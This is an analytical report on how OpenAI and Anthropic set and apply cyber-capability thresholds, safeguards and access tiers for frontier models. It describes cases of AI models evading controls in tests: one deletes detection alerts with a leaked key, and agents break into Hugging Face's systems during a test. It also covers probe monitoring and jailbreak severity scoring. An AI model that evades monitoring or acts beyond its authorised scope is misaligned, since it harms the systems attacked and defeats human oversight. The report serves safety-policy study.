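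OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill:

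- To test the discovery and exploitation of flaws, it used capture-the-flag challenges that require professional-level knowledge.
- For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its challenges three times each, without telling the model what the flaw was or giving it the source code.
- For whole operations, it used a cyber range with 15 scenarios. The model had 16 attempts at each scenario and needed to succeed once.

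OpenAI considers good results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Failing any one of them gives OpenAI grounds to rule High out. A model that passes all three may still fall short of High, but OpenAI applies the safeguards as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

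The model's advantage over GPT-5.2-Codex came mostly from the cyber range, where it passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High. But on CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, it scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 runs. OpenAI doesn't give the pass marks in the system card, so outsiders can't tell how close either model was to them.

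OpenAI largely did not test the "reasonably hardened" part of the definition. It acknowledged that its range did not yet represent a hardened target, one with defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack in progress. In the closest scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to avoid detection software. At first, it set off too many alarms. It then found a key that the designers had left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed. Using the key is a realistic sign of skill, since real networks contain similar mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model could beat the defences OpenAI meant to test.

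The outside evidence was also mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attacks on simulated networks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse than the older model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

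A strict reader of the definition could have put GPT-5.3-Codex below High on this evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless called it the "first model that hits 'high'" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted alongside the company's more careful statement. Both descriptions led to the same safeguards, but Altman's means that the model has the abilities in the definition. The company's statement that it can't rule out High leaves open that the model may only have done well on tests that are easier than the definition.

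For this release, OpenAI also developed profiles of the threat actors it was worried about, but it left them out of the system card. It described their operations as sustained campaigns that rely on custom infrastructure and specially made tools, and that aim at espionage, coercion or large-scale financial damage. It classed phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware separately, as conventional abuse. On RAND's scale, the sustained campaigns would probably start at around OC3, the level of ten experienced professionals working for several months. The unpublished profiles might therefore be mostly of organised groups, although the model's help could allow a smaller group to run such a campaign.

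### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

High soon became the normal level for OpenAI's best models. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. It later classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six out of ten, so the level covered a wide range of ability if the benchmark stayed roughly the same.

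On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

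By 1 September, OpenAI had written in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with more of the evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The most important evidence came from long laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and some common research tools. The model could also use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

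One target was a widely used web browser. Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, produced a working attack that broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's security features. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The other was the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws and written an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

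The standard benchmarks were less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks for known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web programs. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a new version with 20 flaws that had become public after the model's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

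Irregular also found a big improvement. On its tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

### How OpenAI read "many" and "hardened"

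When OpenAI announced the Critical finding, it said in plain language that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description is easier to satisfy than the threshold because it leaves out three requirements: "critical" systems, exploits "of all severity levels" and no "human intervention".

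The system card doesn't give a number for "many". It describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system in OpenAI's laboratory, and mentions the browsers, phones and databases in Irregular's tests. If "many systems" means many computers, a single flaw in a popular browser or operating system could be enough, since the same software may run on an enormous number of machines. The evidence is weaker if the phrase means many different products, although the software listed is important and varied. The published results include no attacks on industrial control systems or payment networks, the sort of targets in two of the three catastrophes that OpenAI lists in its threat model.

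OpenAI and Irregular seem to have used "hardened" differently. OpenAI counted an official browser release and a securely configured operating system as hardened targets. Irregular classed some of its targets as fully hardened and saw no success against those. Both findings can be true, since a product with strong built-in protection can still be easier to attack than the same product inside a carefully run network. But a tester using Irregular's classification would have been much less sure that Astra had reached Critical.

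The browser test also raises a smaller question about whether Astra worked "without human intervention". The experts noticed that it had attacked a weakened version of the browser and told it to continue with the public one. Astra developed the second attack without technical help, but an attacker without the experts' knowledge might have missed the error and stopped after 29 hours with an exploit that didn't work on real users.

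OpenAI could have avoided these questions by staying with its position of 7 August. Its rules already required stricter safeguards when it couldn't rule out Critical for a model, so they didn't require the stronger finding it made later. OpenAI erred on the side of caution by reading the evidence generously. The finding didn't delay the model's release for long. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development, but it restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It also judged that Astra's safeguards made the risk low enough for release.

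### Attackers in the safeguards

In assessing Astra, OpenAI considered "both well-resourced actors and smaller operations". It asked whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort they needed to find flaws, develop exploits and sustain an intrusion. This is the nearest the system card comes to a statement about uplift in cybersecurity, and OpenAI doesn't publish separate answers for the two groups. The card's threat model for biological and chemical weapons describes attackers in more detail, distinguishing lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents, and considering how the obstacles might differ for each.

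Identity matters much more when OpenAI decides who can use which abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the restrictions shortly before the release. OpenAI at first made advanced cybersecurity work available only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses more requests.

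Vetting has a large effect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of broader cyber tasks. An attacker who gets into the programme, or steals a participant's account, therefore has a far more useful tool than a member of the public. This is why OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model.

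These programmes separate trusted defenders from everyone else, but they don't distinguish amateurs from professionals. A skilled spy with a convincing employer might pass a check that an honest teenager would fail. OpenAI clearly needs to think about attackers to run its safeguards, but the safeguards don't supply the attacker tier missing from its thresholds.

### Is High too vague?

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, criticised OpenAI's cyber thresholds. He thought the High threshold "sounds pretty vague". He also pointed out that it requires "automating", although AI might give human hackers an enormous boost before it automates their work. He thought the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high".

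The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex supports the complaint about vagueness, but OpenAI still applied safeguards. It couldn't establish whether the model had reached High, and its rule in such cases is to treat the model as if it had. Under that rule, a vague threshold can lead to safeguards earlier than a precise one, because it is harder to show that a model is below a vague threshold. The rule is weak where it relies on tests to raise that doubt. Until February 2026, OpenAI could keep a model below High because it missed the pass mark on one test, and OpenAI set the pass marks itself.

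His point about human hackers has held up better. All three tests for GPT-5.3-Codex measured what the model could do alone. The system card has no cyber experiment comparing people who used the model with people who didn't, even though OpenAI's December restatement of High included models that "meaningfully assist" with intrusions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex might already have given such help when OpenAI placed them below High, and the tests in the system card would not have revealed it. Astra's assessment was also mainly about autonomy. OpenAI noted that in most vulnerability research with AI, a human suggests ideas and stops the model from following dead ends, but it deliberately left that person out of its laboratory tests.

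There is a decent argument for doing so, because a model that can break into a hardened browser alone can very likely help a person do the same. A positive result on autonomy is therefore also strong evidence of uplift. A negative result is much weaker evidence about uplift, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro. This makes tests of autonomy better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at ruling this out, but OpenAI used them mainly to rule out that a model had reached High.

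A model reached Critical sooner than "extremely high" might suggest. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it less than 17 months after publishing version 2 of the framework, and seven months after it first treated a model as High. This must be largely because the models improved very quickly, since an AI that finds zero-days in a browser and breaks into it in under two days would have been extraordinary in April 2025. But the wording was also a factor, because a strict interpretation of "many hardened real-world critical systems" could have kept Astra at High for some time.

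Stein-Perlman was less worried about misuse than these criticisms might imply. He considered the stakes fairly low for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company would probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse and could withdraw the model. This argument is most convincing for amateurs, who try things repeatedly and leave traces. A well-resourced group that wants a single exploit for a particular target might need the model for only a few days and have good reasons to keep quiet about the result. So whether withdrawing the model is enough depends a good deal on the attacker, whom OpenAI's thresholds don't specify.

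### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. The press described the plan in stronger terms. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) called it a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

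OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by late November. It still used the April 2025 wording when it judged Astra in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says OpenAI was "working on a framework" for documenting the safety of its training runs, which may or may not be the new Preparedness Framework. In early November, the entries at the top of OpenAI's *Safety* page included a system for stopping AI workloads and a specialised cybersecurity model, but no new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is an overview of the company's safeguards from training to release.

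The August announcement has nothing about attackers' skills or resources. OpenAI wants the new version to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures and apply them during training as well as after release. These changes address the kind of attacker involved in the Hugging Face incident, an AI model that goes beyond its instructions. They would not clarify whether the High threshold refers to amateurs, small organisations or states.

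## Anthropic: defined attackers for biological weapons, no cyber threshold in the main policy

Anthropic describes attackers in more detail than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but only for chemical and biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy specifies the education, money and staff of the people a model might help to make such weapons. The policy has no threshold for hacking. An earlier version listed cyber operations as a danger Anthropic was still investigating, but the company dropped that entry when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic decided not to release a model to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking.

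### The attackers in the weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject as an example of a basic background. A model reached the higher one if it could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" that had expert teams. These were weapons programmes, not groups of hackers. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) traces the higher threshold to version 2.1, from 31 March 2025.

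Anthropic chose different safeguards for the two kinds of attacker. The lower threshold required ASL-3 (the third of its "AI Safety Levels"), which comprised protections against misuse and against model theft by anyone other than a state. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4, which it had not yet specified.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the state programme with "threat actors" and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. The threshold now included private groups with enough money and skill. The weapon also had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.3 (May 2026).

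Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest version. A model now reaches the higher threshold if a "well-resourced team" could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The weapon only has to be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

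Anthropic defines most of these terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. A "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

| Version | Less capable attacker (weapons) | More capable attacker (weapons) | Cyber operations |
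|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "moderately resourced state programs" | Under assessment, no threshold |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Same | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | No entry |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same | A "well-resourced team" | No entry |

The current wording nearly describes an experiment. A tester could recruit several people with recent PhDs, give some of them the new model and the others a model from 2023, and ask specialists whether either group's plans still needed a specialist's help. The test would be slow and expensive, and it would have to stop short of building a real weapon. But testers who had read the footnotes would recruit roughly the same sort of people, whereas under Google's cyber threshold one tester could reasonably recruit students and another retired intelligence officers.

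The change from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" may be smaller than it sounds, since a few million dollars is not much for a state. That amount is more than the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation and within the $10 million it allows for an OC4 operation, but the comparison is rough because RAND's figures are for hacking.

### The cyber entry that Anthropic removed

Version 2.2 had a separate table for capabilities that needed "significant investigation", and cyber operations was the only one in it. Anthropic defined it as "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this entry in versions 2.1 and 2.2, so it seems to have been unchanged since version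 2.0 in October 2024.

The entry specifies neither an attacker nor a baseline. A model could "enhance" the attacks of a beginner or of an intelligence agency, and Anthropic did not say which it was worried about. The word "destructive" also fits the examples poorly, because attackers who make an intrusion hard to detect often want to steal secrets and may not want to destroy anything.

Anthropic said it had not set a threshold because it wasn't yet clear what level of ability would be dangerous or what safeguards that level would need. It added that by the time models reached that level, evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, document important results and consider restricting or phasing access to models with advanced cyber skills.

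These promises were weaker than the ones attached to the weapons thresholds. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a weapons threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. For cyber capabilities, Anthropic could comply with the policy by recording its results, even if they were alarming.

Outsiders could easily miss the difference. The Frontier Model Forum's table of companies' cyber thresholds, published on 13 February 2026, listed Anthropic's definition as a capability threshold alongside Google's. Eleven days later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which does not include the definition.

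*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's older policy got the highest score, but it was only 34%. The median was 18%.

The threshold table in version 3.4 has four rows: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. The research row could still cover hacking. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should argue convincingly that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", have become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include harm from hacking. But the threshold applies only when a model can do the work of Anthropic's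 researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and a model could be capable of very dangerous hacking well before then. Making this argument is also a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

### Possible reasons for leaving cyber out

Neither the changelog nor the announcement of version 3.0 explains what happened to the cyber entry, but the announcement gives Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite as a whole. Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because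 more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

This argument works better against biological thresholds, which Anthropic kept, than against a cyber threshold. Testers can't safely let a model help release a pathogen, but they can give it a copy of a web browser and learn within days whether it can break in. It is harder to know who would use that ability and how much damage would follow, a question Anthropic had answered for biological weapons by describing a team of attackers.

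Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that it thought one company could not provide some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest level of security for model weights, SL5, was "currently not possible". This could explain some reluctance to set a cyber threshold that refers to states, since the natural safeguard would be security against states. A threshold that refers to amateurs or criminal gangs would not require such strong security.

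Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe may partly explain why its main policy has no cyber threshold. The policy uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage could exceed the figure in California's law, but it would be very unlikely to destabilise global systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the company's criteria for choosing which dangers to prioritise. Anthropic considers how large and likely the damage is, whether AI clearly adds to the danger, and whether the scenario is plausible in light of history. It also gives more weight to prevention when early warning would be hard to get. The report has sections on the four dangers in the policy's table but none on hacking, so Anthropic doesn't show how hacking would rate against these criteria.

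Hacking would surely meet the criterion about AI's role. It might fit the criterion about history less well, because cyberattacks are common and none has killed people on the scale of a pandemic. If amateurs began to use a model for serious attacks, their many clumsy attempts would probably give defenders early warning and some time to respond before a disaster. But a state group that used the same model to enter a power company's network quietly might give no warning for years. The case for leaving hacking out therefore depends partly on which attacker Anthropic has in mind.

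### The compliance framework and its legal status

Anthropic's formal levels for cyber risk are in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published the framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's new law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyber offence as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control over AI. Anthropic's announcement describes a "tiered system" for evaluating models against these risks, but doesn't include the wording of the cyber tiers or specify which attackers they apply to.

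California's law requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework, but the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it dropped the cyber entry from its voluntary policy without mentioning this in the changelog. The loss was small because the entry had never required any particular safeguard, but the removal shows that a company can change a voluntary policy without listing the change.

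Anthropic might not have included cyber offence in either framework if regulators had not asked for it. In the same announcement, it described its proposal for a federal law that would require developers to assess serious risks. Its examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from misaligned AI. The list did not include hacking, although it was not meant to be complete.

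### From Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic has tested its models' hacking ability throughout these changes. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the model on attacking websites and networks, breaking cryptography, exploiting flaws in programs and reverse-engineering software. It also used Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges.

Opus 4 was also the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The deployment safeguards mainly addressed the use of chemical and biological weapons by people with modest resources and expertise. Anthropic therefore had a threshold, an attacker and safeguards for the biology results, but under the policy then in force, no score on the cyber tests would have required it to add safeguards.

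Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a much harder case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human guidance and, in many cases, write a working exploit.

Most of the existing tests were also too easy for it. Anthropic gave it 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges, and it solved every one in all ten attempts, so Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer very informative about the best models. On CyberGym, the model had to find known flaws in real open-source software from a rough description of each. It had one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks and scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

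Anthropic built another test from the Firefox browser. An earlier model had found 50 kinds of crash in version 147, which Mozilla had since fixed. Mythos Preview had to decide which of them an attacker could exploit, then write an attack that ran its own code. It had 250 attempts and succeeded far more reliably than the older models. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic ran the test again without them. Mythos Preview still did better than the other models. Across both tests it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success was not a complete attack on a real user.

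All of these tests measure what the model can do by itself. The cyber chapter of the system card doesn't describe an attacker or compare how much the model would help a beginner and a professional, but the biology chapter includes two uplift trials. Outside testers judged that the model could, on its own, attack small company networks with weak security, which comes closer to describing a target.

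Anthropic gave the model only to a limited number of partners, and only for cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. This was the biggest restriction it had placed on a new model, but according to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had written that policy to decide such matters, but it had assessed the model against the policy's four dangers and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

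Anthropic monitored the model for misuse with probes, small programs that read its internal activity. The probes covered three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as making computer worms; risky work that professionals also do, such as writing exploits; and everyday work, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic blocked none of these for Glasswing partners, because it had already checked who they were. It planned to block the first kind, and most of the second, in any model with strong cyber skills that it released to everyone.

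The system card does treat the model itself as a possible attacker. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had taken this precaution. Version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the cyber entry, took effect on 24 February, the same day staff got access to the model that best fitted that entry. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic must have begun rewriting the policy much earlier.

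### Safeguards after Mythos Preview

For the next generation, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. Both have the same underlying abilities, so whether the safeguards apply depends entirely on who the user is.

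Anthropic also decides on safeguards by comparing its models with one another. Claude Sonnet 5 was much worse at hacking than Mythos 5 and somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of the two Opus models. These comparisons serve as a kind of threshold, and they are easy to make because Anthropic can run the same tests on all its models. But outsiders can learn little from them about when a model becomes dangerous, or why Anthropic put the line between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

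Training choices can also limit a model's hacking ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributed that model's relative weakness at cyber offence partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Anthropic described its later top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and Mythos 5.1 scored well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the system card.

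In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Recent incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Hacking can therefore affect the company's formal risk assessment when the model is the attacker, but not when the model helps a human attacker, because the table has no row for that kind of misuse.

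When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in 2026, it explained that its cyber safeguards sort requests into four groups. It blocks ransomware, sabotage of physical systems and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as writing exploits or moving through a network after a break-in. Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimacy of such work depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and it plans to keep blocking it until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users. It allows much of the lower-risk work but blocks a large share to be safe, and it tries not to block ordinary defence.

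One blocked activity is what Anthropic calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot, especially complex ones that usually only top security experts could identify. This definition includes both a baseline and a level of human skill, which Anthropic's old cyber entry lacked.

### A severity scale that considers the attacker's skill

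In the same post, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Jailbreaks are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic developed the draft with its Glasswing partners and asked for criticism.

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

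- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it.

Anthropic can't set the final level below the one given by the sum, but it can raise it if the scoring seems to underestimate the danger, for example when a jailbreak produces a new critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with no capability gain scores zero overall, however easy it is to use.

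IT Brief New Zealand reported that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, or substantially cuts the skill, time or resources that a harmful task takes. RAND uses similar measures to separate its five levels of attacker. Anthropic does not divide attackers into tiers, but an assessor must consider whether the output would speed up experts or only help novices. Output that greatly speeds up experts can receive the highest score for capability gain.

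This reverses the usual emphasis of the industry's frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum found mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers. Yet if a jailbreak produces many possible exploits and only a few of them work, Anthropic lowers its score because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. A novice would gain little from such a list, but an expert might gain a lot, since checking ten candidates can be much quicker than finding one. The right score depends on whose gain the assessor is measuring, which the draft does not fully specify.

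The baseline on this scale changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been serious because no other tool could. The same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. In contrast, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses a fixed baseline of a world with only the AI of 2023.

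Both choices suit their purposes. A company deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak should consider what attackers can already get elsewhere. A moving baseline would work less well for a capability threshold, because the same model would look safer each time a competitor released something similar.

### Does it matter that nothing triggers a safeguard?

Mythos Preview is good evidence for Anthropic's approach. The company had no cyber threshold and still kept the model from the general public. OpenAI, which had two thresholds, released GPT-5.3-Codex while it was unsure whether the model had reached the lower one. Anthropic also restricted access and phased the release, which were roughly the steps version 2.2 had suggested considering. A fixed threshold from 2024 might have added little. It might even have done harm if Anthropic had set it at a benchmark such as Cybench, which its models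 later solved completely, or if it had required the same restrictions for defenders as for everyone else.

This evidence is limited because it comes from an easy decision. A model that breaks into major browsers and operating systems gets attention with or without a policy, and Anthropic could easily identify partners who would benefit from early access. It is less clear what would happen if a model were only somewhat better at hacking than the last one and a competitor were about to release something similar. A threshold is most useful in such a case, because the company has agreed in advance to stop and examine the model.

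Anthropic itself used to make this argument. In its announcement of version 3.0, it said the policy had succeeded as an "internal forcing function", and credited the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop better ways to block dangerous biological content. Nothing in the policy now puts the same pressure on the company to improve its cyber safeguards. Staff may have worked just as hard on them because of the law, customers or their own concern, but outsiders have no promise to check the results against.

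The missing cyber threshold also affects who examines the risk. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Exceptional hacking ability alone would not trigger this requirement. When Anthropic starts using a new model internally, the policy requires a prompt public analysis only if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A model that is dangerous mainly because human hackers could use it might not need one.

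To prevent the theft of models that help a well-resourced team make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It makes no such recommendation for models that help hackers. In February 2026, Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, or the ten or so non-state groups with resources like those of a state. These attackers are also the best able to use a stolen hacking model, which would run without classifiers, probes or checks on its users.

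## How an undefined attacker changes the verdict of a test

To test whether a model "significantly helps attackers", a tester must first specify who the attackers are, what tools they would have without the model, what operation they are attempting, and how much improvement is enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specify the attacker or the amount of improvement in their cyber thresholds. Until someone does, the claim that a model has crossed the threshold is neither true nor false, except in extreme cases such as a model that helps nobody.

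When a threshold doesn't describe an attacker, readers can easily assume one without realising it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) sorted companies' cyber thresholds by the attackers they describe. They put Google DeepMind's under "highly skilled", although the threshold they quote, from version 3.0, mentions no attacker. They also criticise companies for often not specifying whether a novice or an expert is using the model, and warn that testers who leave out experts may underestimate the risk.

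### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose testers measure how often three kinds of attacker can break into a mid-sized company's well-maintained network and lock its files within a month. They compare attackers who have the model with attackers who have no generative AI. The figures are invented.

| Attacker | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Percentage points gained |
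|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.1% | 4% | 40 | 3.9 |
| Criminal team | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 |
| State unit | 60% | 66% | 1.1 | 6 |

Beginners gain by far the most as a ratio. If every attempt costs the same, the cost of each successful attack also falls 40-fold for them. That would meet the threshold in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which was a tenfold saving for any attacker. Magic, a smaller AI developer, also uses a tenfold saving in its cyber threshold, but only for a "malicious expert actor". The model falls well short of that standard, because the criminals' costs fall 2.5-fold and the state unit's hardly change. OpenAI's first framework gave a time saving of more than twofold as an example of what would count at its Medium level. Both the beginners and the criminals would pass that mark.

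In percentage points, the criminal team gains almost four times as much as the beginners. Under a ten-point threshold, the model would therefore count as dangerous only because of the criminal team's gain.

A tester might instead set the threshold at a chance of success above 50%. Only the state unit exceeds that, and it already did before it had the model. If the model must raise an attacker's chance from below 50% to above it, no attacker in the table qualifies.

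One way to choose between these readings is to state added risk in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so if deaths from both rose by 5%, nearly all the extra deaths would come from heart attacks. The beginners' 40-fold gain is a little like the rise in shark deaths, because it starts from almost nothing. But the ratio is still informative, since a beginner without the model would need about 1,000 attempts for one success, which in practice means never, while a persistent beginner with the model needs about 25.

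The baseline can change the verdict too. If a free model already gives beginners a 3.5% chance, the new one adds only half a point. Eight releases in a row could each add that much, taking beginners from almost no chance to 4% without any single release looking significant. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a "slippery slope", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected across the industry. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it attributes to the new model attacks that people could have carried out with the free one.

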